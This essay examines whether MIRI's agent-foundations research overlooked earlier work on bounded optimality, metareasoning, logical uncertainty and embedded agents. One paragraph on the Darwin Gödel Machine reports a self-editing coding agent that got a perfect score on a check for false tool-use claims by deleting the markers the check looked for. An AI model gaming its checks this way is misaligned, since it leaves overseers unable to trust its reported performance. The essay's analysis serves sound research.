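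Philosophers had tried similar strategies. In 1975 Saul Kripke used a fixed-point construction to describe a language that contains its own truth predicate and leaves the liar sentence neither true nor false. In 2000 Petr Hájek, Jeff Paris and John Shepherdson analyzed the liar in a logic with degrees of truth from 0 to 1, where its value is exactly ½. Their result is very close to the theorem about probabilities, but degrees of truth are not probabilities. In their logic, the value of "A and B" depends only on the values of A and B, whereas the probability of rain and snow together also depends on how often the two coincide. The theorem about probabilities therefore does not just restate these older results in a new notation.

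The older literature might have been more useful as a warning. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the probabilistic system suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as systems based on proof. Vann McGee had shown in 1985 that several attractive principles about truth, taken together, make a theory ω-inconsistent. Such a theory proves that some number has a certain property, and also proves of each particular number that it doesn't. Similarly, the agent in the paradox is sure that the button will get pressed at some time, but doesn't press it at any particular time. Someone who knew McGee's theorem would have had good reason to look for this failure from the start.

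### From proofs to expected utility and testing

Tiling research has since moved away from proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities. They study when an agent that maximizes expected utility and follows updateless decision theory (UDT) would want to modify itself. They hope the theorems will eventually help people decide when to trust an AI system, and when an AI system should trust its successor. In *Seeking Collaborators*, which explains why he works on tiling, Demski says that tiling is a severe requirement, ruling out many decision theories that might otherwise look good.

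Their first theorem concerns the repaired UDT, which chooses a complete policy at once. They assume that utility depends only on how the agent outwardly behaves. A policy that includes rewriting oneself then has the same expected utility as a policy with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting:

E(*u* | self-modifying policy) = E(*u* | equivalent policy without self-modification)

In *Understanding Trust*, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The paper says that, to its authors' knowledge, no tiling theorem for updateless decision theory (UDT) had been published before. But the idea behind the theorem is familiar from the literature on planning. Robert Strotz's consistent planner wants a device to bind her because she expects to abandon her best plan. Under Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, people should do whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves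 to do, and someone who already does that doesn't need such a device. *Understanding Trust* cites neither Strotz nor Meacham, and traces the concern with dynamic consistency to Yudkowsky's 2010 paper on timeless decision theory.

Demski and colleagues themselves find this theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, so there is no later self for the agent to trust. They turn to Dai's original version, which chooses one action at a time. Here the agent doesn't know what it will do later, only that it will follow the same decision rule. Dai's original agent can fail to coordinate with itself, which may give it a reason to rewrite itself, so they have to assume that no such problem arises. Under this and several other assumptions, they again show that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself.

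One of the theorems' assumptions is very strong. The agent must expect its later choice to turn out at least as well as the best action would, even though it doesn't know which action that is. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The theorems also cover only self-modifications that change the agent's response to a single observation. The paper describes the results as preliminary and suggests that a realistic theorem would have to deal with an agent's uncertainty about its own calculations. The theorems may owe something to work on dynamic consistency, but Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is not a precedent for them, because it justifies each rewrite with a proof.

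Engineers have abandoned proof more completely. In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and Jeff Clune published the "Darwin Gödel Machine", a system that edits the code of its own programming assistant. It keeps an archive of versions, picks one, has it propose a change to itself, and tests the result on programming tasks. The underlying language model stays the same. Over repeated rounds, the assistant's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise because the system doesn't have to prove anything.

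Testing has its own weakness, because a rewrite can improve the score without improving the system. In one experiment, Zhang and her colleagues wanted to stop the assistant from falsely claiming to have used tools. They scored each version by checking its output for special markers, and one version got a perfect score by removing the markers.

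## Did it overlook the existing theory of limited reasoners?

A program that looks for proofs before it acts has to decide when to stop looking. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine takes the time it spends searching into account. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists had studied this problem for decades before he designed it, and had built up a theory of how a reasoner should use limited time and memory. In MIRI's 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein also start from the fact that real reasoners are limited, but they hardly mention this theory.

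### The cost of thinking

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon pointed out that people and firms can't do all the calculations that expected utility theory requires. He suggested that they "satisfice", meaning that they stop searching once they find an option that reaches a preset "aspiration level". Someone selling a house satisfices if she takes the first offer above $300,000. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) grant that Simon's work helps describe real decision-makers, but say that it didn't yield a general method for designing good ones. For some problems one can calculate the best aspiration level, but that level is the only part of the design that can vary.

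The statistician I. J. Good proposed a more general standard in 1971. An agent with "type I" rationality maximizes expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort, while one with "type II" rationality takes that time and effort into account. In 1987 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz studied algorithms that return better answers the longer they run, so that a program can weigh a better answer against the delay. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then treated each computation as an act with its own expected utility. Computer scientists call such reasoning about reasoning "metareasoning".

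Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A is worth 10. Option B is worth either 6 or 12, and the agent thinks these equally likely, though it could find out which by doing a calculation. If it chooses now, it takes A, because B has an expected value of only 9. If it does the calculation first, half the time it will find that B is worth 12 and take B, and half the time it will find that B is worth 6 and take A. It can then expect

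½ × 12 + ½ × 10 = 11

The calculation raises the expected result from 10 to 11, so the agent gains 1 minus the value of the time it takes. If that time is worth 0.4, the agent gains 0.6 by calculating. If the time is worth more than 1, the agent should take A at once. Now suppose that B is worth either 6 or 9. The agent would still learn something from the calculation, but A is better either way, so the calculation is worth nothing.

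An agent that follows this rule has to estimate the value of each calculation it might do, and making the estimate also takes time. Deciding whether the estimate is worth making takes time too, and so on. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, counts this regress among the best-known paradoxes of the subject. Russell and Wefald dealt with it in practice by working out parts of the estimate in advance, so that the agent could judge calculations quickly while running. Russell and Subramanian found such methods useful but saw no reason to think the approximations involved were the best possible.

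### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian's solution was to judge whole programs. They imagine a designer with a particular machine *M*, a probability for each environment *E* that it might have to work in, and a utility function *U*. The value of a program *l* is

V(*l*) = Σ P(*E*) × U(*l*, *M*, *E*)

where U(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the utility of what happens when the machine runs the program in that environment. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine can run has a higher value.

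Chess shows why it matters that the machine can run the program. A program that searched the whole tree of moves would eventually find the best one, but under tournament rules it would run out of time and lose. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 programs, most of which don't play legal chess. At least one of them must have the best expected score on that computer against given opponents, whether or not anyone can find it. The standard therefore never requires more than the machine can do. It also stops the regress, because the designer chooses the program before the agent has to act.

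Russell and Subramanian proved which programs were best in some simple cases. In one, a machine sorts mail and must choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the coming ten seconds. The machine has three procedures for reading an address. The first takes 2 seconds and earns an average reward of 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. A program that runs only the third will finish in time for three letters in ten, so it earns 0.21 on average. A program that runs all three in order earns

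0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

because half the time it has only the first procedure's answer when the letter arrives, and three times in ten it also has the second's. The third never finishes. The program that relies on the most accurate procedure is therefore not the best one.

For harder problems they proposed a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets this standard if speeding up its machine by some fixed factor would let it do at least as well as any other program does on the original machine, for all sufficiently large problems.

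Judging complete programs in advance resembles the repaired version of updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent compares complete policies under its prior. Russell and Subramanian compared judging programs to an older change in ethics, when some utilitarians began assessing general rules instead of individual acts. But the environments they define respond only to what an agent does, which excludes a predictor that reads the agent's program and fills a box accordingly. So they hadn't anticipated UDT's answer to Newcomb's problem.

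Psychologists have since applied bounded optimality to people. In 2020 Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a method called resource-rational analysis. A researcher specifies the problem a person faces, the mental operations available and how much time and effort each one takes. The researcher then works out which strategy gives the best results after accounting for that time and effort, and compares it with what people actually do. One application is anchoring, the tendency to start from an initial number and adjust it too little. If each adjustment takes time, stopping early can be the best strategy even though it leaves the estimate biased. Russell and Subramanian thought Simon's descriptive project lacked a general framework, and this method provides one.

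### What MIRI's researchers knew and cited

Soares and Fallenstein discuss limited reasoners under two headings in their agenda, logical uncertainty and "Vingean reflection", their name for reasoning about a more intelligent successor. They argue that an agent faces logical uncertainty whenever it considers the consequences of a plan or the effects of running some software.

They cite Haim Gaifman's 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, but nothing by Simon, Horvitz, Russell and Wefald, or Russell and Subramanian. They cite Good only for his 1965 prediction of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. They cite Stuart Russell twice, on combining logic with probability and on inferring what people want from their behaviour. So they knew some of Good's and Russell's work, but it is hard to tell whether they missed the rest or thought it irrelevant.

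The omission makes one of their claims misleading. They write that many existing tools for studying reasoning, including game theory, assume that reasoners know every logical consequence of what they believe. That is true of standard game theory, but game theorists had been studying limited players for decades. In 1985 Abraham Neyman studied a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. Players with unlimited reasoning power always defect in equilibrium. Neyman showed that there is an essentially cooperative equilibrium if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian discuss his theorem as a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory rather than time.

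Soares and Fallenstein also said that their problems were "certainly not very crowded". Whether that was right depends on how broadly one defines the problems. Artificial intelligence researchers held a symposium on limited rationality in 1989, and by 1995 Russell and Subramanian wrote that many researchers were designing agents with limited computational resources. Far fewer were asking how an agent could come to trust a more intelligent successor.

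MIRI's researchers soon filled most of this gap. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues cite Simon and several works by Russell and Wefald. They say that a good method of reasoning should be able to focus on the claims that matter to a decision and use no more effort than it needs. They trace this requirement to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1967 asked for a version of probability theory that accounted for the effort of thinking, and they admit that their own algorithm doesn't meet it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, refers readers to Russell and Wefald's book for a long discussion of the subject. Critch was also an author of *Logical Induction*.

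The agenda neglected the existing theory of limited reasoners but didn't reinvent it. Soares and Fallenstein didn't propose a rule for deciding when to stop thinking or define the best program for a given machine, both of which were already part of that theory. The theory hadn't answered their questions, so neglecting it did less harm than it otherwise would have.

### Does bounded optimality leave the safety question open?

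A defender of MIRI can argue that it did not. For Russell and Subramanian, the utility function defines the designer's problem and doesn't have to appear in the program. They judge a program only by its results, so their definition doesn't say how it should estimate the probability of an unproved theorem or decide whether to trust a successor. Even a designer who found the best program might not understand why it worked. Russell and Subramanian accepted this and agreed with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating". Soares and Fallenstein, by contrast, wanted designers to understand why their program worked.

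The definition also leaves the hardest part of the problem to the designer. To compare two programs, she has to know how well each would do. If the environment is known and deterministic, this is a mathematical question, and she may be as uncertain about the answer as mathematicians are about an unproved conjecture. Russell and Subramanian could prove their results because their mail sorter is so simple. An AI system that builds its own successor is itself the designer, and it too has limited time for the comparison. Bounded optimality implies that it should choose the successor that will do best, but doesn't explain how to recognize that successor.

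This is a good defence on bounded optimality, but it doesn't answer the objection from metareasoning, which is about how an agent should direct its own thinking. Russell and Wefald had also noticed the difficulty with mathematics. In a passage that Critch and Krueger quote, they observed that probabilities estimated in limited time, which Good had called "dynamic probabilities", can't obey the standard axioms. The agent in the example above has such a probability when it gives B an even chance of being worth 12, although a calculation it hasn't done yet already determines B's value.

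Metareasoning also bears on Vingean reflection. Fallenstein and Soares start from the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. If an agent could predict its successor's actions in detail, it would already be as intelligent as the successor, so an agent has to reason about a smarter successor more abstractly. According to MIRI's summary of their paper, the usual framework of expected utility maximization doesn't reflect this principle, so they reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs. They considered formal proofs the best available model of abstract reasoning, though they thought real agents were unlikely to rely on proofs alone.

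Yet an agent that calculates the value of thinking does something similar within the expected utility framework, because it decides that a calculation is worth doing before it knows the result. Yudkowsky noticed the connection in a 2016 article also called *Vingean reflection*. Chess players who decide to think for another minute can't predict their thoughts, but they wouldn't bother if they expected those thoughts to be aimed at losing. Similarly, the chess computer Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves against Garry Kasparov. They ran it because they understood how it searched for moves and could conclude that it was trying to win and was good at it.

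The two cases differ in where the trust comes from. The calculation in the example is worth 1 only if its result is always right. Suppose it gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. When it reports that B is worth 12, B's expected value is 12 − 6*e*, so the agent should take B only if *e* is below one third. In that case the calculation is worth

½ × (12 − 6*e*) + ½ × 10 − 10 = 1 − 3*e*

minus its cost. With an error rate of 10 percent it is worth 0.7, and with an error rate of one third or a little more it is worth nothing. An agent can learn the error rate of a routine calculation from experience. A successor that will be far more intelligent and act in unfamiliar situations has no record to learn from, so its maker has to judge its reliability from its design. The theory of metareasoning needs a figure for reliability before it can say anything, and MIRI's researchers wanted to know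 how an agent could justify that figure. Their question was different, then, but a comparison with metareasoning would have been the easiest way to explain how.

### Logical uncertainty

The older literature on logical uncertainty comes closer to MIRI's question. The laws of probability require that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Every mathematical truth follows from "1 + 1 = 2" in the logician's sense, so these laws require anyone certain of that sum to be certain of every digit of π. Good had recognized the problem by 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested demanding only as much consistency as a person's reasoning so far can support. Daniel Garber approached the problem through the history of science in 1983. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it, and it still counted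 as evidence for his theory. Garber thought this made sense if scientists could learn the logical fact that the theory implied the oddity. In 2004 Gaifman proposed a way to assign probabilities to statements of arithmetic when the reasoner's resources are limited. Even so, MIRI said in 2015 that no satisfactory theory yet existed.

Garrabrant and colleagues offered what they called a partial solution, based on a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Every day a theorem-prover adds to the list of proved statements, and traders buy and sell shares. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are not. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit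 its prices. Suppose a share's price kept swinging between below 40 cents and above 60 cents. A trader could repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60, making at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle down. For similar reasons, if no efficient strategy can predict the late digits of π, a logical inductor must learn to give each one about a 10 percent chance of being a 7. The algorithm combines more and more traders into a single large one, and each day finds prices at which that trader would not trade.

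Garrabrant and colleagues name many precedents for their betting criterion. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended the laws of probability in the 1930s by showing that a bookmaker can take money from anyone who breaks them, and Hacking had already asked for a weaker version of this test. Garrabrant and colleagues call their own approach similar to Hacking's "in spirit", and say that their market bears a "heavy resemblance" to one that Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock described in 2012. Their long review of related work doesn't name Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, who had rebuilt much of probability theory on a similar idea in *Probability and Finance* (2001). Shafer and Vovk test a series of forecasts by letting a gambler bet against them. The forecasts are bad if he multiplies his money many times over without ever risking debt. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023)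 applies a similar test to beliefs that change over time, without assuming that they change by Bayes's rule. Such bets normally pay out once the outcome is known, but some mathematical statements can never be proved or disproved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty, explains that Garrabrant and colleagues deal with this by valuing a trader's shares in every possible world that is consistent with the proofs so far. For example, once the theorem-prover has shown that two statements can't both be true, one share in each is worth at most a dollar in total, even if neither is ever settled.

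The main novelty is that one criterion, which a computer can satisfy, yields so much of what earlier writers had asked for. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that a good reasoner might have, many of them from Good, Savage, Hacking and Gaifman. They designed their algorithm for only two of these, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders can't exploit it, and then proved that it has ten others. It can't have all seventeen, because some of them are incompatible. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run. In 2018 MIRI announced that Vanessa Kosoy had adapted the algorithm's methods to ordinary sequence prediction, which doesn't involve logic. Neither the precedents that Garrabrant and colleagues discuss nor Shafer and Vovk's book contains such an algorithm, so the failure to mention that book is an omission of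 credit more than a sign of reinvention.

### Back to decisions

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to an agent that faces an endless series of choices. The agent considers hypotheses that each recommend an option and predict a reward. Roughly, it must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations yield the high rewards they predict.

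The choice between A and B might come up repeatedly, with a new calculation determining B's value each time. If no efficient hypothesis can predict the results, the agent learns to treat B as a lottery worth 9, and takes A. If some efficient hypothesis can accurately forecast when B will be worth 12, the agent learns to take B on those occasions, and its average reward rises from 10 towards 11. The gain is the same as before, but the theory limits how long a hypothesis may run instead of subtracting a penalty for its running time. An agent deciding whether a particular calculation is worth doing still needs the kind of estimate that Russell and Wefald studied.

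Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a "folk theorem" for games between such agents. Game theorists use that name for a result about which of many possible outcomes players can settle on. Ordinary theories of rational choice lead to contradictions in these games, because each player is part of the other's environment and tries to predict a reasoner who is predicting it. This difficulty doesn't arise for Neyman's machines, which are too simple to reason about each other.

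Critch and Krueger say that the theory of logical induction still doesn't put an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do, or estimate how much computation the reasoner will need for a given task. Bounded optimality defines the limit as the performance of the best program for a given machine. But nobody knows how to calculate this limit outside simple cases like the mail sorter.

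## Who had already studied agents inside their environment?

In Russell and Subramanian's theory, a machine exchanges signals with its environment, but nothing in the environment can alter its program. Real computers are part of the world they deal with, so other things in that world can damage them, copy them or predict what they will do. In *Embedded Agency*, which first appeared in 2018 as a series of illustrated posts, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argued that this fact lies behind most of the problems that puzzled them and their colleagues at MIRI. The paper surveys obstacles informally and offers no new theorems, so calling it a reinvention means claiming that others had already found the obstacles, or a way past them.

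### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every version of the game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change.

Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical version of Alexei. It treats its environment as a computer program that receives its actions and returns observations and rewards. Before AIXI has seen anything, it gives each possible program *q* the weight

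2^(−ℓ(*q*))

where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI discards the programs that conflict with what it has observed. It then takes the action that promises the most reward, averaged over the programs that remain. No computer could carry out this calculation. AIXI is therefore not one of the programs it considers, and it has no hypothesis on which the world contains AIXI.

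Emmy can't reason like this, and Demski and Garrabrant sort her difficulties into four problems. "Decision theory" is the problem of comparing her options when her choice is just another fact about the world. "Embedded world-models" is the problem of understanding a world too big to fit in her head. "Robust delegation" is the problem of improving herself or building a successor when she can't foresee what the result will do but needs its goals to match hers. "Subsystem alignment" arises because she is made of parts. If she sets up a part of herself to make money, it may propose plans that make money but ruin everything else. She can also create such a part by accident when she searches many possible programs for one that works. Evolution, for example, selected organisms for reproduction and produced people who want many other things.

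Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the main precedent for delegation. Most of the other older work bears on decisions and world models.

### The choice between 5 and 10 dollars

An agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and it wants only money. It knows its own source code and the rules of the situation. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form

if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*

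If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5; otherwise, it takes the 10. Let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose S is provable. If the agent searches long enough, it will find a proof and take the 5.
2. It will then get 5 dollars, so the first half of S is true.
3. It won't take the 10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of S is true too.
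4. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent's formal system can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the 5. Its belief about the 10 is true only because it doesn't take the 10. The problem can also arise without the rule that made the agent take the 10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that accepts any proof about both bills and looks for short ones first. This agent takes the 10 in the simple case, but when the consequences are harder to work out, the misleading proof can be shorter than the straightforward one.

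Giving the agent some doubt about what it will do doesn't reliably help. Suppose it almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects turning right to end in disaster, because it would be malfunctioning, so it keeps turning left. Demski and Garrabrant use the example of an agent leaving a 10-dollar bill on the table to argue that a question from MIRI's 2014 agenda, how a program can consider an act it won't perform, still had no good answer. They don't expect future AI systems to make that mistake.

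### Should an agent predict its own choice?

The difficulty also has a version without proofs. An agent that follows EDT needs the probability of each state *s* given each act *a*, which is

P(*s* | *a*) = P(*s* and *a*) / P(*a*)

If it is certain that it won't take the 10, then P(*a*) is zero for that act and the formula gives 0/0.

Philosophers had noticed problems here long before MIRI existed. In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn argued that a theory of decision should contain no probabilities for the agent's own acts. She chooses by considering what each act would lead to and how much she would like that outcome, so the probability that she will perform it plays no part. The usual way of measuring a probability, by the odds at which she would bet, also fails here, because if someone offers her good odds on her taking the 10, she can accept the bet, take the 10 and collect her winnings.

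Isaac Levi argued that deliberation "crowds out" prediction. Suppose a woman is sure that she will choose rationally, and has worked out that taking the 10 is rational. She is then certain that she won't take the 5. On Levi's view, an act she is certain she won't perform isn't open to her, so taking the 10 is her only option and she has no choice to make.

This is the same problem, in which an agent that knows too much about its own choice can no longer compare its options. Levi and Spohn responded by forbidding the agent to assign probabilities to its own acts. The ban is disputed even in philosophy, where Alan Hájek argued against it in "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" (2016). It is also hard to apply to a program. The agent with the two bills assigns no such probabilities but deduces something from its source code, so a designer enforcing the ban would have to specify which deductions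 to block.

Demski and Garrabrant discuss a mechanical substitute, apparently without knowing of the philosophers' debate. Whenever the agent becomes too sure of its next act, it does something else. This keeps it from ever being certain, and over many rounds it learns what its alternatives lead to. But it learns what happens when it acts unpredictably, which may not be what it needs to know. For example, an excellent judge of character might be interviewing candidates for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can't foresee a random theft, so a guard who steals at random may get away with it, but someone who steals as a matter of course won't get the job. Demski and Garrabrant could have found an earlier statement of the problem and a proposal to criticize in Levi and Spohn, but not a solution.

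### Knowing a world that contains the knower

Emmy can't store a perfect model of her world, because the model would have to include her, and therefore itself. The philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer proved a version of this in 1995. Suppose an observer's memory has 3 bits and the rest of the world has 2. The memory has 8 possible states, and the world, including the memory, has 32. Each memory state can identify at most one state of the world, so at least 24 go unidentified. This counting argument isn't enough if the memory has infinitely many states, so Breuer also required that a memory state can only describe a world in which the memory is in that state. If two worlds differ only outside the observer, the observer is in the same state in both, so it can identify at most one of them.

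The physicist David Wolpert showed in 2008 that any device that answers questions about a universe containing it must get some wrong, however powerful it is and whatever the laws of physics. The simplest example is the question "Will you answer 'no'?" Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example, in which someone tries to map the route of an unfinished road, but the builders see each map and build the road differently to prove it wrong.

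Breuer and Wolpert state the same obstacle more exactly than Demski and Garrabrant do, and prove that it is unavoidable. Demski and Garrabrant want to know how an agent should reason once it accepts this limit, which Breuer and Wolpert don't address. Breuer's theorem rules out telling every state of the world apart, but an agent could still have a correct description of the world it is in. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions and still be unable to work out most of what follows from them, so it would still face logical uncertainty.

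Economists had studied a related problem in games. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players learn to predict one another if each starts with a "grain of truth", meaning some positive probability for what the others will actually do. Such beliefs are hard to find, because each player would have to be more complicated than all the others to reason about them. Demski and Garrabrant cite Kalai and Lehrer, then describe a solution by Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, who were working on MIRI's problems.

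Their solution is a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. It avoids contradiction by answering at random when it has to. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely than not to print 1, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle must answer "yes" exactly half the time. If it answered "yes" less often, the program would usually print 1, so the oracle should always answer "yes". If it answered "yes" more often, the program would usually not print 1, so the oracle should always answer "no". Agents that share such an oracle can reason about one another as ordinary parts of the world, though they still need unlimited time to think. MIRI's researchers took this problem from economics, credited the economists and added something new.

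### Agents as physical parts of a world

John von Neumann had put machines inside a simulated world by the early 1950s. His world was a grid of cells, each of which changes according to the states of its neighbours, and he designed a pattern of cells that builds a copy of itself. The machine contains a description of itself that leaves out the description, which avoids an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. It first follows the description as instructions for building the new machine, then copies the description without interpreting it. This solved the problem of self-description, although von Neumann's machine doesn't choose anything. Programmers use the same trick, called "quining" after the philosopher W. V. Quine, to write programs that refer to their own code, and Demski and Garrabrant use it to let their agent reason about itself.

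Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) came much closer to Demski and Garrabrant's subject. Orseau and Ring complained that existing theories, including AIXI and Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, treat the agent's computation as happening outside the environment. They warned that an agent may take foolish risks if it doesn't realize that something could alter its memory or its computer. They removed the separation in two steps. In the milder version, the environment can rewrite the agent's code and memory, but a separate device still runs the code. In the full version, the environment runs the code too. Their *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* deals only with memory.

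The agent is then just a string of bits that somebody places in the world, which the world goes on to transform. If πₜ is what that string has become by step *t*, and *h* is its history before then, the value of the history is

V(*h*) = Σ ρ(πₜ | *h*) × [γₜ × *u*(*h*, πₜ) + V(*h*, πₜ)]

Here ρ is the probability that the world produces πₜ next, *u* is the utility at that step, and γₜ is the weight the step receives. Among initial strings up to some maximum length, the best agent is the one with the highest value. In one example, the world is the Game of Life, a simple descendant of von Neumann's grid. The agent is a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial square might have to detect them and move out of their way.

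Orseau and Ring therefore had the central idea six years earlier, and more precisely. They also noticed that the boundary between the agent and its world may blur as soon as the two interact, and asked what then makes it the same agent. But their formula ranks initial strings from outside. They wrote that only those who write the initial program exercise "genuine choice", though the programmers are part of the world too. Demski and Garrabrant objected that this defines intelligence from the standpoint of a superintelligent designer outside reality, while Emmy has to work out how to think from inside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, grant that Orseau and Ring's model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but think it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

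The neuroscientist Karl Friston marks the boundary with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system's inside from its outside. The usual example is a cell's membrane. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the inside gives you no more information about the outside. Like Demski and Garrabrant, Friston treats agents as parts of a physical world, but a blanket describes an agent whose boundary is already clear. Exact copies of an agent fit this definition poorly, because you can learn what happens inside one by looking inside the other.

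### Robots that don't model everything

Roboticists building real machines faced the problem of a world too large for the agent to represent in full. In the 1980s Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed a theory of "situated automata". They defined a machine in a given internal state as knowing a fact if that fact holds in every situation in which the machine could be in that state. If a wire in a robot carries a current only when there is a wall within a metre, the robot knows about the wall whenever the current flows, even though it stores no sentence about walls and draws no inferences. Rosenschein and Kaelbling used this definition to design machines that provably know certain facts. Their work partly resembles MIRI's hope that designers would understand why their systems work. But the designer does all the reasoning, and must already know which situations are possible in each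 internal state.

Rodney Brooks built robots out of layers of simple reactions, with no central model of their surroundings, on the principle that "the world is its own best model". Philip Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi (1987) played a video game, as Alexei does, but kept track only of things that mattered to it at the time, such as "the bee that is chasing me". Pengi was outside its game and had a clear input and output, so even an agent that isn't embedded can do without a complete model. Agre and Ian Horswill's *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997) used the word "embedding" for an agent's structural relation to its surroundings, including its habits and social position. They called the limits on an agent's resources and viewpoint "embodiment", which is closer to Demski and Garrabrant's point that an agent is smaller than its world.

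For agents with modest tasks, the roboticists avoided the problem of world models. Their methods don't tell an agent how to evaluate a plan whose consequences it has never encountered, so they don't solve Demski and Garrabrant's version of the problem.

Of these precedents, Demski and Garrabrant cite only Orseau and Ring. MIRI's researchers had known that work for years. Fallenstein and Soares's 2014 paper on self-reference had the phrase "space-time embedded intelligence" in its title and appeared in a conference volume that Orseau co-edited. Overlooking the other precedents probably led to few wasted proofs, because *Embedded Agency* contains hardly any proofs. But its readers missed Levi and Spohn's debate and exact statements of the limits on self-knowledge.

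### Later research on embedded learners

Wyeth and Hutter checked a usually unproven assumption about an obvious way to embed AIXI, which is to let it predict its own actions along with everything else, using the same weights. In a very simple world that always returns the agent's last action, they found that the agent never reliably learns the pattern for some sequences of actions. But an adversary has to choose those sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever produce one itself. A small correction to its probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment. They regard MIRI's version of AIXI, which uses reflective oracles, as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, although it still requires unlimited computation. Hutter's opinion carries some weight because he invented AIXI.

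Researchers on machine learning reached the subject from another direction. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's "big world hypothesis" (2024) is that the world is bigger than any agent in it, so an agent does better to keep adapting than to settle on a fixed solution. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, derive this limit by placing the agent inside a world like the Game of Life. They then propose that it should seek "interactivity", defined as

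K(future) − K(future | past)

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, either from nothing or with its past behaviour as input. An agent that repeats itself scores close to zero because its future is simple. One that behaves randomly also scores close to zero, because its past is no help in predicting it. In their experiments, ordinary deep networks couldn't keep up a high score, while simpler linear ones could.

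Lewandowski and colleagues credit Demski and Garrabrant, Orseau and Ring, and Javed and Sutton, and compare their boundary with Friston's Markov blankets. They cite neither von Neumann nor Wolpert, whom MIRI's researchers also overlooked. They also prove that their agent is equivalent to an ordinary learner with inputs and outputs if everything that can affect its internal state over a given number of steps passes through its input. Alexei's position is therefore a special case of theirs, but the proof doesn't help Emmy when the condition fails.

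Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further into decision theory. Most of them work at Google, and they include Hutter. Their agent considers whole universes that contain it, and predicts its own actions and observations. It can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents, as in EDT. In the prisoner's dilemma with Schwarz's sentences, let *m* be the probability that the other prisoner does the same as the agent. The average sentence is then *m* + 10(1 − *m*) years for silence and 5*m* years for confession, so the agent stays silent if *m* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent that favours simple universes will expect some similarity between itself and its environment, because a program that describes two similar agents is shorter than one that describes two different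 ones.

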